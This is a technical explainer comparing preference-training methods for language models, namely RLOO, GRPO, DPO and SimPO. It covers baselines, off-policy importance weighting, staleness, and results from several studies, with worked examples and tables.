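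The same fact lets us subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. As long as $b$ doesn't depend on the response it applies to, the extra term $-b\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)]$ is zero and the estimate stays unbiased. The baseline also makes the estimate from each batch much less noisy. In the pool from the previous section, with scores of 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, an update without a baseline would push up all four responses, including the worst. Over many batches the better responses would still gain probability over the others, since probabilities have to sum to 1, but any single batch would mostly reinforce the responses that happened to be sampled.

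Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, sampled several outputs for each input and used the others as the baseline for each one. Their test problem was to find short routes through 20 points, and Ahmadian and colleagues later applied the idea to preference training. The RLOO estimate for a group of K responses is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}A_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i),\qquad A_i=R(y_i)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(y_j)$$

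Lambert explains that leaving out a response's own reward makes its baseline independent of that response, as the proof requires. If the four example responses are fresh samples at the first update, the policy still equals the reference model, so the KL term is zero and the rewards depend only on the scores.

| Score | Mean of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
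| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.6 |

RLOO weights every token in a response by that response's advantage. Ahmadian and colleagues treat the whole response as one action because the scorer evaluates only complete responses.

GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, here 0.55, from each reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. It also usually clips probability ratios and keeps the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss.

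RLOO uses the size of the gaps between scores, which DPO does not. If four responses score 1.0, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, DPO on all six pairs would push the second response up. RLOO gives it an advantage of −0.22 and pushes it down, along with the third and fourth.

The KL term matters once the policy differs from the reference model. Suppose the policy generates the same four responses again after the best one's log-probability has risen by 3 and the worst one's has fallen by 3. With $\beta=0.1$, the rewards are now 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4, and the best response's advantage has dropped from 0.6 to 0.2. All advantages reach zero when $r(y)-\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ is the same for every response. Rearranging this condition gives the optimal-policy formula that DPO starts from.

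In *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) derived a different baseline, one that minimises the variance of the gradient. Under a simplifying assumption, it is the group's mean reward, with each reward weighted by response length. In their on-policy tests on maths problems, single-attempt accuracy differed from GRPO's by about half a point at most.

### Why stored responses break the estimate

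If an older model $\mu$ wrote the responses, unchanged RLOO averages over $\mu$'s responses instead of those of the current policy $\pi_\theta$. The baseline then changes the expected gradient, because the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over $\mu$'s responses is generally zero only while the two models are identical. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that a positive baseline adds a push away from $\mu$ in this case, and a negative one adds a pull towards it.

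Stored bad responses cause more serious trouble because they come back on every pass. In on-policy training, a response that becomes unlikely also stops appearing in the samples, so training pushes it down less often. Without a KL penalty, the worst response in the example has an advantage of −0.6 whether its log-probability is −42 or −420. Le Roux and colleagues show that with rewards of +1 and −1 the resulting objective has no upper limit, because training can always raise it by driving a bad response's probability closer to zero. DPO also pushes stored losers down, but its sigmoid weight shrinks as the gap between winner and loser grows.

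They tested this on the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K. Llama 3 8B generated 16 solutions to each of 7,473 training questions, and they trained with each method for one pass over the stored solutions, with no KL penalty and no baseline for REINFORCE. REINFORCE improved accuracy at first, but accuracy then collapsed, and by the end most of the output was degenerate. DPO, trained on pairs from the same pool, performed much better. This setup resembles design (a), but with plain REINFORCE instead of the leave-one-out version.

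### Importance weights, truncation and clipping

The standard correction multiplies each stored response's contribution by its importance weight, $\pi_\theta(y)/\mu(y)$. A response that the current policy writes twice as often as the old model did counts double. The weighted average over $\mu$'s responses equals the plain average over the policy's, so the estimate is unbiased again, even with the baseline.

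A response's importance weight can become very large or very small because it is the product of one probability ratio per token. If each of 200 tokens has become 2% more probable, the response's weight is $1.02^{200}\approx52$, and if each has become 2% less probable, the weight is about 0.018. In a batch of 100 responses where one has a weight of 52 and the others have a weight of 1, that one response supplies about a third of the total weight. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is about 8, so the batch is roughly as informative as 8 equally weighted responses.

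In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicts when REINFORCE and GRPO updates become too noisy. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and uses a baseline that minimises variance under the importance weights.

A cruder fix is to truncate the weights, for example at 1, which makes the estimate less accurate on average but also less noisy. Le Roux and colleagues compared full importance weighting with their own method, TOPR, which gives every correct solution a weight of 1 and truncates the weights of wrong ones at 1. The push against a wrong solution therefore fades as its probability falls. Under the default settings, the two methods reached similar accuracy on GSM8K. The gradients kept growing with full weighting, but a standard cap on gradient size limited the damage. The researchers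 then raised the cap from 1 to 100 and made 60% of the solutions wrong. With full weighting, the model's share of bad solutions rose from 12% before training to 31%, while TOPR still improved on the starting model.

The TOPR experiments also cast doubt on using the group mean as a baseline for stored data. Leave-one-out advantages sum to zero within each group, so the responses above and below the baseline always have equal total weight. TOPR worked best on GSM8K and MATH (a harder set of competition problems) when correct solutions had only 10 to 20% of the total weight, regardless of their share of the pool. This may not apply to plain RLOO, which lacks the truncation that makes it safe for TOPR to weight wrong solutions so heavily.

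Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning method for language models before RLOO and GRPO, avoids the long product by using a separate ratio for each token. *COPC* (2026) gives its clipped objective for responses from a stale policy $\mu$. Each token $y_t$ contributes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

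where $A_t$ is the token's advantage. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token in a good response stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a bad response stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. The ratios of 1.02 from the example are well inside this range, so each token keeps a weight of 1.02 and nothing compounds to 52. In exchange, the correction is incomplete, since it ignores how likely the current policy is to write the text that comes before each token. Lambert notes that RLOO's advantages can also go into this clipped objective.

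Clipping has little effect when responses are nearly fresh. Ahmadian and colleagues found that it affected less than 5% of their PPO loss on average, and that removing it made no meaningful difference. On a stored pool, however, clipping can stop learning. PPO made little progress in the GSM8K experiment because the probability ratios for most solutions soon left the permitted range. This is especially likely when the objective uses one ratio for the whole response, as Le Roux and colleagues write it. For a 200-token response, an average rise in probability of less than 0.1% per token is enough to cross the 20% limit.

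*Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) lists several newer variants. CISPO limits the importance weights, GPPO separates clipping from the gradient to preserve useful gradients, and M2PO controls the average squared weight. All such corrections require the old model's probabilities, but the paper notes that the version of the policy needed to compute them may no longer be available.

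### A squared loss with RLOO's gradient

The KL penalty inside the reward makes it possible to train on stored responses without importance weights. $R(y)$ is the explicit score minus DPO's implicit reward, so RLOO's advantages measure how far the differences between implicit rewards are from the differences between scores. Sun and colleagues turn this mismatch into a loss, which with their reward scale set to 1 is half the sum of the squared advantages:

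$$\mathcal{L}=\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_k^2$$

To find its gradient, hold the responses fixed and differentiate. Each reward $R(y_k)$ appears in its own advantage with a coefficient of 1, and in each of the others with a coefficient of $-1/(K-1)$. The total factor on $\nabla R(y_k)$ is therefore

$$A_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}A_j=\frac{K}{K-1}A_k$$

since the advantages sum to zero. The score doesn't depend on the weights, so $\nabla R(y_k)=-\beta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_k)$, and

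$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\,\frac{\beta K}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_k)$$

A step against this gradient equals the RLOO update multiplied by a positive constant. This holds wherever the responses come from, but the result is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected reward only when the responses are freshly sampled from the current policy. In that case, RLOO takes one step, discards the responses and samples new ones, rather than trying to minimise $\mathcal{L}$ on a fixed set.

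On a stored pool, repeated steps with the same formula amount to a regression that fits differences in implicit reward to differences in score. In the example, the fit is perfect when the best response's implicit reward is 0.9 above the worst one's. Training therefore has a stopping point, unlike REINFORCE without a KL penalty. A policy that matched the score differences between all possible responses would be the optimal policy for on-policy RLOO. A real pool contains only a few responses per prompt, so the loss does not directly constrain the rest. The loss also gives most weight to the kinds of responses that the old model often generated, even if the current policy rarely generates them. The leave-one-out run in design (a) is therefore a test of this regression.

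The squared loss also connects RLOO to the pairwise methods. Apart from a constant factor, $\mathcal{L}$ is the sum of $\big(R(y_i)-R(y_j)\big)^2$ over all pairs in the group. With two responses, it penalises the squared difference between the implicit reward gap and the score gap. IPO has the same form with a fixed target gap, and DPO replaces the square with a log-sigmoid.

*Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, uses the sum over pairs under the name Contrastive Policy Gradient, mostly on offline data but also on fresh online samples. The report credits the method with strong guarantees, including that it can estimate the optimal policy from offline data. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) dispute its robustness to off-policy data on theoretical and experimental grounds. For their own experiments, they built a modified version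 of RLOO called Proximal RLOO. The two positions may conflict less than they seem to, because a guarantee about where training would end with enough data doesn't rule out poor results from a limited number of updates.

### Leave-one-out training on stored code

Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, applied leave-one-out advantages directly to stored data. The data came from CodeNet, a collection of programs that people wrote for about 4,000 programming problems. Because people wrote the programs, there were no old model probabilities for computing importance weights, and the researchers used none. Each group had four Python programs for the same problem, with at least one correct and one incorrect.

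A program scored +1 if it passed all its tests, −0.1 if it failed some, −0.6 if it crashed and −1 if it didn't compile. In a group with one program of each kind, the advantages are about 1.57, 0.10, −0.57 and −1.10. Training would therefore slightly raise the probability of the program that failed some tests, because its score is higher than the average of the other three.

The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and tested them on APPS+, which has three levels of difficulty. For the 7-billion-parameter model, these are the percentages of problems solved in a single attempt:

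| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.50 | 7.01 | 1.42 |
| SFT | 9.21 | 11.30 | 1.38 |
| Leave-one-out advantage | 6.98 | 10.31 | 2.06 |
| GRPO-style advantage | 7.72 | 12.14 | 2.67 |

Offline leave-one-out training improved on the starting model at every level, so stored data didn't cause the collapse seen on GSM8K. It beat SFT only on the competition problems. Even on those, the share of problems solved within ten attempts fell from 8.22% to 8.04%, while the GRPO-style advantage raised it to 11.54%. The single-attempt gains at competition level are small (0.64 percentage points for the leave-one-out advantage and 1.25 for the GRPO-style one), and the results have no error bars. On MBPP, an easier set of Python problems, leave-one-out training left the 7-billion-parameter model at its starting score of 64.4%.

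With leave-one-out advantages, the half-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing on APPS+. Its score on interview problems rose from 0.06% to 0.12%, compared with 1.87% for SFT. It reached 2.15% when the researchers used the exponential of the GRPO-style advantage as the weight. They suggest that small models may need a different reward scale. But the exponential also makes every weight positive, which turns training into imitation with extra emphasis on the better programs. A model that can solve almost no problems may simply need examples to imitate. The study has no on-policy RLOO run, so it can't show how much performance was lost by training on stored responses.

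### How much staleness each loss tolerates

Most large training runs fall somewhere between using fresh responses and using a fixed pool. In asynchronous training, some GPUs generate responses while others update the model, so each response is slightly out of date by the time training uses it. Wu and colleagues point out that even without this delay, nominally on-policy training is a little off-policy, because the software that generates text computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model.

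Noukhovitch and colleagues measured the effect of staleness on PPO, RLOO and online DPO. They trained a Pythia model with 410 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger reward model as the ground-truth judge. Before each round of training, the current policy generated enough responses for $s$ updates. Training was fully on-policy at $s=1$, while at $s=64$ the policy generated responses only four times in 256 updates.

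PPO did best at $s=1$, but both PPO and RLOO lost much of their performance as $s$ rose. Online DPO kept far more of its performance up to $s=16$ and was the only method that still learned reasonably well at $s=64$. The RLOO runs used the modified version meant to handle stale responses, so the comparison, if anything, favoured RLOO. The main text gives one response per prompt for RLOO, which is too few for a leave-one-out baseline, but the appendix gives two, the same as for online DPO.

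They also sampled two responses and trained the model to imitate the better one, to check whether DPO's advantage came from having two responses to choose from. This method also lost performance with stale data, so they suggested that DPO's robustness comes from contrasting a winner with a loser. DPO's fading sigmoid weight is plausibly part of the reason. SimPO's loss has the same feature, but they did not test SimPO. Larger policies were also more robust to stale data. With 2.8 billion parameters, online DPO at $s=64$ still came close to its best result.

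Evidence on GRPO is mixed. Hao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths problems, using either one or two updates per batch of responses. On AIME, an American maths competition, single-attempt accuracy was 55.4% with one update and 53.5% with two on the 2024 problems, and 38.4% and 36.2% respectively on the 2025 problems. The two-update runs also used clipping, a small entropy bonus and half as many questions per update, so staleness may not explain the whole difference. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) found no overall drop in performance with a 1.5-billion-parameter model when the policy that generated responses stayed fixed for 10 iterations at a time.

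Methods designed for stale data can use much older responses. Huang and colleagues report stable training with responses up to 128 steps old. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* uses another squared loss that doesn't require on-policy samples, and reports high accuracy even as the delay grows. The simple off-policy method in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) matched or beat GRPO on competition maths and code generation while using its samples more efficiently. These results show that policy-gradient training can tolerate stale responses with a suitable loss, but they don't show that ordinary RLOO can.

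Training on responses from one update earlier doesn't seem to hurt online DPO. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B as a chatbot both asynchronously, with this delay, and on-policy, without it. Each version won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written responses, but the asynchronous run took 38% less time. On GSM8K, a smaller model reached 52.6% with asynchronous online DPO and 52.2% with the on-policy version. They ran RLOO on GSM8K only on-policy, and it reached 50.0%, so this experiment doesn't show how the delay would affect RLOO.

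*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out a problem with using GRPO in asynchronous training: an update has to wait until every response in a group is finished, and the responses that finish early grow staler in the meantime. RLOO has the same problem, because it needs the scores of all the other responses in the group to compute each one's baseline.

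## Does SimPO do better than DPO on the same pairs?

Neither method wins consistently. On chat benchmarks, where a strong model judges open-ended answers, SimPO has usually matched or beaten DPO, most clearly when the score corrects for length. On tests with right and wrong answers, DPO has more often scored higher, sometimes by a wide margin. But two of the studies where DPO did better used settings for SimPO that probably lowered its scores.

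### Chat benchmarks

Meng and colleagues made the original case for SimPO in 2024, with four starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned two of these from base models themselves, and took the other two as released instruction-tuned models. Within each setting, DPO and SimPO trained on the same pairs. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one of its own. Its length-controlled win rate is designed to cancel the judge's taste for longer answers. Arena-Hard has 500 harder, mostly technical questions and makes no such correction. These are the win rates in per cent:

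| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

SimPO led in all eight comparisons, although the last gap is within the margin of error. A third benchmark, MT-Bench, barely separated the methods.

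Better preference labels raised both methods' scores but removed SimPO's lead on only one measure. Meng and colleagues relabelled the pairs for Llama 3 8B Instruct with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, and trained again. SimPO had led by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval's raw win rate, but the two methods now tied at 47.5%. SimPO's lead on Arena-Hard hardly changed, at 1.3 points, and its lead on AlpacaEval's length-controlled score grew from 4.4 points to 5.5. DPO's answers were now about 13% longer than SimPO's, which lowers DPO's length-controlled score. Results were similar with Gemma 2 9B, a stronger starting model, where SimPO led by 4.6 points on the length-controlled score and by 0.2 on Arena-Hard.

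Researchers who were promoting neither method found smaller differences. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, used DPO and SimPO as baselines for a method of their own. They trained 225 models with each method, chose the best on a validation set, and labelled all the data with ArmoRM. The AlpacaEval 2 results cover two starting models and two datasets:

| Model and dataset | Length-controlled: DPO | SimPO | Raw: DPO | SimPO |
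|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3 SFT), Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 53.7 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3 SFT), UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 34.3 | 39.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 49.8 | 49.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 34.8 |

On the length-controlled score, SimPO beats DPO by a large margin in one comparison and a small margin in two, and ties in the fourth. On the raw score, each method leads at least once, and with standard errors of about 1.8 points, even the larger gaps are borderline. The compared models may also have been trained on different pairs, because each method's best model could come from any of six ways of preparing the data, some using the dataset's own responses and others using new ones from the starting model.

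In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) found a near tie between SimPO and DPO. They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, on one dataset about safety and helpfulness and tested it on another, with a separate reward model as the judge. In direct comparisons between the best run of each method, SimPO won 51.1% and DPO 47.5%. SimPO's answers were 23% shorter, and its model's KL divergence from the SFT model was about 21% lower, even though SimPO's loss has no KL penalty.

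### How much of the difference is length

Meng and colleagues added SimPO's length normalisation to DPO, which isolates one of the differences between the two losses. On the Mistral base model, whose preference data had a strong length bias, this raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0%. SimPO scored 21.5%, so length normalisation accounts for nearly all of its lead there. It accounts for none of SimPO's lead on Mistral Instruct, where winning and losing responses were of similar length. The same change lowered DPO's score from 26.8% to 21.7% on that model, while SimPO reached 32.1%.

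SimPO depends on the normalisation much more than DPO does. Without it, SimPO fell to 11.9% on the base model and 19.1% on the Instruct model, below ordinary DPO in both cases. Removing the margin lowered the scores less, to 16.8% and 30.9%.

SimPO doesn't always make answers shorter either. On AlpacaEval 2, the SimPO version of the Mistral base model wrote answers 26% longer than the DPO version's. SimPO's biggest lead on Arena-Hard, 7.5 points with the Llama 3 base model, also came with answers that were 25% longer. Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length, so some of that lead may reflect the judge's preference for longer answers.

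Matrenok and colleagues also looked for length bias in the trained models. For Llama on Magpie-Air, SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's on average, but length was linked just as strongly to a higher implicit reward. They calculated this reward with DPO's formula for both models. ArmoRM's training was meant to remove length bias from its scores. Two methods that used those scores directly showed much less length bias, so Matrenok and colleagues suspect that turning scores into pairs brings the bias back.

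### Tasks with right and wrong answers

DPO's clearest win on a checkable task comes from the same study. Matrenok and colleagues trained the Llama model on LeetCode programming problems and measured the average share of test cases that its programs passed. DPO raised this share from 20.9% to 30.2% (±1.4 points), while SimPO raised it to 22.3% (±1.4 points). They suggest that SimPO's length normalisation suits conversation better than code. SimPO had as many training runs as DPO, so a smaller search can't explain the gap.

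Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found even larger gaps when they trained models to obey system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. They put four base models through the same supervised stage and then trained each with DPO or SimPO on about 30,000 pairs. In a third of the pairs, the winner came from GPT-4o and the loser from Mistral 7B, so much of the data was off-policy. The results for Llama 3 8B, in per cent of cases passed, were:

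| Test | SFT only | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten cases based on real system prompts | 46.0 | 64.9 | 48.5 |
| Conversations with distracting examples | 24.6 | 66.7 | 28.4 |
| Precise instructions in the system prompt | 59.4 | 77.9 | 63.2 |
| Rules that users try to break | 72.9 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| Guarding an access code | 73.1 | 77.1 | 73.4 |

On the first three tests, DPO beat SimPO with all four models, by 12 to 40 points. Results on the two security tests were mixed. SimPO led by 10 points on rule-breaking with OLMo 2 7B and by 6 on the access code with Qwen 2.5 7B, where DPO had made the model worse than SFT alone.

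The different learning rates complicate this result. Mu and colleagues trained DPO at 10⁻⁵ but SimPO at 10⁻⁶, because SimPO was unstable and did markedly worse at rates similar to DPO's. They attribute this to SimPO's lack of a KL penalty. At 10⁻⁶, SimPO improved on the SFT model by no more than 4 points on any of the first three tests. Those models look barely trained, and a rate between the two might have narrowed the gap. The study is better evidence that DPO tolerated a high learning rate on this data than that SimPO at its best is so much worse than DPO.

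### The OXRL study across model sizes

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested whether the ranking depends on model size. The study introduces OXRL, a code base in which 51 training methods share the same data handling, optimiser and evaluation. Li trained four sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct on GSM8K. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to the training problems, and the SFT runs used the reference solutions. Li fully fine-tuned the three smaller sizes. The 7B model used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. These are the percentages of the 1,319 test problems that each model solved:

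| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO (online) | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

SimPO scores well below DPO at the three smaller sizes and 2 points above it at 7B. Li calls this a complete reversal of the ranking, attributes it to scale, and recommends SimPO for models of 7B and above trained with LoRA.

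The 7B lead is too small to support that recommendation. Two points is 26 problems, and the sampling error is about 1 point for each model. Each 7B result is also effectively a single run, because a bug kept the random seed from affecting the order of the data and repeated runs came out identical. Li later found the bug and repeated the 1.5B runs and some of the 3B runs with working seeds, but not the 7B runs. Two of the new 3B DPO runs, which differed only in their seed, scored 16.5% and 12.4%, a wider gap than the one between SimPO and DPO at 7B.

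The reversal also depends on how the evaluation reads the answers. The scores above use a strict rule, which accepts an answer only in the expected format. A more lenient rule looks for a number anywhere in the response. Li reports both for the original runs, before the seed repair:

| Size | Strict: DPO | SimPO | Lenient: DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.2 | 43.4 | 49.8 | 43.1 |
| 3B | 16.5 | 6.9 | 42.9 | 40.6 |
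| 7B | 83.9 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 81.0 |

Under the lenient rule, DPO leads at all three sizes. Li reads SimPO's higher strict score at 7B as a sign of unusually well-formatted answers. But good formatting should bring the strict and lenient scores closer together, and SimPO's strict score is 5 points above its lenient one. The evaluation software's lenient rule takes the last number in the response as the answer, so the SimPO model may often have given a correct answer and then written another number after it.

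The scores in the 3B column also mostly reflect format. The untrained model solved 62.9% of the problems under the lenient rule and 10.7% under the strict one. SFT, DPO and SimPO all lowered the lenient score to between 40% and 45%.

To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li also trained the 3B model with it. SimPO scored 6.9% with and without LoRA, and DPO scored 16.0% with it and 14.4% without. LoRA therefore had little effect at 3B, but Li didn't test its effect at 7B, where there was no full fine-tuning run. The 7B runs may also have differed from the 3B runs in more than size, since they took about 27 times as long (330 minutes against 12 for SimPO) with only a little over twice as many parameters.

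#### The online arm and its cost

Of these studies, only Li's includes an online method, SGRPO, which is a version of GRPO with a token-level loss. It sampled four fresh responses per prompt and used no KL penalty. At 1.5B parameters, SGRPO scored highest of all the methods, averaging 58.0% over three seeds, 9 points above DPO. At 0.5B it scored slightly below DPO, perhaps because a model that small produces too few correct solutions to learn from. This is a design (b) comparison, so the 9-point gap combines the effects of a different loss, fresh responses and more feedback.

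Online training didn't guarantee a good result. Two other GRPO variants, GSPO and CISPO, reached only 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5B, and CISPO's training broke down numerically. Li left SGRPO out at 3B and 7B because each run needs two GPUs, so SimPO ranked first at 7B among offline methods only.

An SGRPO run used 2.8 GPU-hours at 1.5B, compared with 0.33 for DPO, and 6.1 at 0.5B, compared with 0.07 for DPO. SimPO was slightly faster than DPO, taking 14 minutes instead of 20 at 1.5B and about 330 instead of 360 at 7B. The study's roughly 240 training runs used about 235 GPU-hours in total, which cost about $705.

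#### Other tests and other losses

The methods score about the same on problems unlike the training data. Li tested the 1.5B models on the harder MATH problems after the same GSM8K training. SFT, DPO, SimPO, SGRPO and KTO (a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad) all scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. SimPO moved from last place to second, but with 5,000 problems the sampling error on each score is about 0.6 points, so the order isn't meaningful. On three general reasoning tests, DPO averaged 59.2% and SimPO 59.0%, against 59.3% for the untrained model. Li concludes that the choice of method matters mainly on the task used for training. The data fit that conclusion, but a test can't rank the methods if training barely changes the scores.

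Li also ran DPO and 19 variants of its loss at 1.5B parameters, with five seeds each. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. ORPO, which adds an imitation term to the preference loss, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but the difference was not significant after the correction.

This is limited evidence that the variants are equivalent. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and with that much noise, a comparison using five seeds can reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. For 12 of the 20 losses, the final training loss was also identical across all seeds, which suggests that the seed fault still affected them.

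Li ranks the loss function last among a developer's choices, with an effect of about 1 point, compared with about 50 for model scale. Most of the scale effect exists before any of this training, since the untrained 7B model scores 56 points more than the untrained 0.5B one.

### SimPO's settings in the OXRL study

Li states in the discussion that every DPO variant used its published default settings, but the table of settings gives SimPO $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$ at every size. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5. The margin $\gamma$ is within their range, but the $\beta$ of 0.1, which is normal only for DPO, is at least 20 times too small.

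Li's values set SimPO's target lead, $\gamma/\beta$, at 5 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token, compared with 0.5 for $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$. At a lead of 5, the winner's typical token is 148 times as probable as the loser's, so the loser's typical token must have a probability below 0.7%.

The small $\beta$ also disables the mechanism that reduces the push on pairs already in the right order. The sigmoid part of SimPO's weight is $\sigma(\gamma-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the winner's current lead:

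| Winner's lead Δ (nats per token) | Weight at β = 2, γ = 1 | Weight at β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |

With the usual settings, a pair has almost no influence once the winner leads by 2, but with Li's settings it still has more than 90% of its starting weight, so training keeps pushing down losers that the model already ranks far below the winners. A smaller $\beta$ doesn't make the updates smaller overall, because the Adam optimiser rescales them. DPO didn't have this problem at $\beta=0.1$ because it sums log-ratios over the whole response, so a pair's weight fades after a modest change per token.

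The SimPO results at 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B therefore show only how SimPO performs with badly chosen settings. Fan and colleagues measured a 3.2% win rate at a target lead of 3, which suggests how much damage an extreme target can do. SimPO might still have trailed DPO with better values, since the same settings did no obvious harm to the strict score at 7B, and SimPO did badly on LeetCode in a study that tuned its $\beta$. Running SimPO at 1.5B with $\beta$ near 2 would settle the question, but Li's settings don't include that run.

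### Sensitivity to tuning

Changing the learning rate can shift SimPO's score by more than the usual gap between SimPO and DPO. Meng and colleagues used SimPO to retrain Llama 3 8B Instruct on the ArmoRM pairs at three learning rates. The length-controlled win rate was 38.8% at 4 × 10⁻⁷, 44.6% at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 53.7% at 10⁻⁶. DPO scored 48.2% on the same pairs, so SimPO beat it only at the highest rate. That rate also cut the model's GSM8K score from 78.5% to 57.4%, while the lower two left it almost unchanged. Gemma 2 9B was far less sensitive, scoring between 71.0% and 72.4% on the chat benchmark at rates from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶.

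The size of the hyperparameter search also matters. In their main experiments, Meng and colleagues considered three values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for DPO, or 12 combinations. For SimPO, they considered two values of $\beta$, six of $\gamma$ and the same four learning rates, or 48 combinations. The best of 48 noisy results tends to beat the best of 12 even if the methods are equally good. The search may also have missed better DPO settings, because none of the learning rates exceeded 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate at which DPO did well for Mu and colleagues. In the study by Matrenok and colleagues, where both methods had the same number of runs, SimPO's length-controlled lead was under 2 points in three of four settings.

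Most developers can't search widely for the best settings, so Ahrabian and colleagues tested how well each method does with merely decent ones. They used about 86,000 GPU-hours to run grids of settings, and compared the runs at the 75th percentile of each method's results as well as the best runs. DPO's share of wins against SimPO fell from 47.5% between the best runs to 44.3% between the 75th-percentile runs, and many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model. SimPO depended less on well-chosen settings than DPO did, the opposite of what Mu and colleagues found.

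The choice of grid explains part of this. DPO's $\beta$ ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50. SimPO's settings stayed close to the values Meng and colleagues had found to work, with target leads between 0.2 and 1.6 nats per token. A developer who starts from those published values can expect similar robustness, but DPO's $\beta$ of 0.1 is far outside the range that Ahrabian and colleagues tested for SimPO.

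## Does RLOO do better than DPO and SimPO on the same prompts?

RLOO beats both DPO and SimPO with an 8-billion-parameter model if the scorer that defines success is available throughout training. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the lead disappears. If RLOO instead has to use a reward model learned from the stored pairs, it can do far worse than DPO. All three results come from Sun and colleagues, who started each method from the same SFT model and used the same prompts and judge. Most other comparisons of RLOO with DPO leave out SimPO.

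### One SFT model, one set of prompts, one judge

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each on 100,000 responses from a much larger NVIDIA model. The prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and preference training used another 120,000 prompts from the same collection. DPO and SimPO trained on pairs from the stored pool, each made up of the best response to a prompt and a random one, while RLOO sampled four new responses to each prompt. The ground-truth judge, a reward model with 340 billion parameters, supplied all the scores.

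The judge also scored the test responses. Each trained model answered 1,024 held-out prompts from the same collection, plus the AlpacaEval prompts, which come from a different source. The win rate is the share of prompts where the trained model's response scored higher than the SFT model's, so 50% means no improvement.

Sun and colleagues chose an artificial judge because ordinary benchmarks may not measure what the training pairs reward. In a trial run, the judge's scores rose steadily during training, while scores on the chat benchmark MT-Bench went up and down with no clear trend. However, scores from a single artificial judge can't show whether people would like the responses better.

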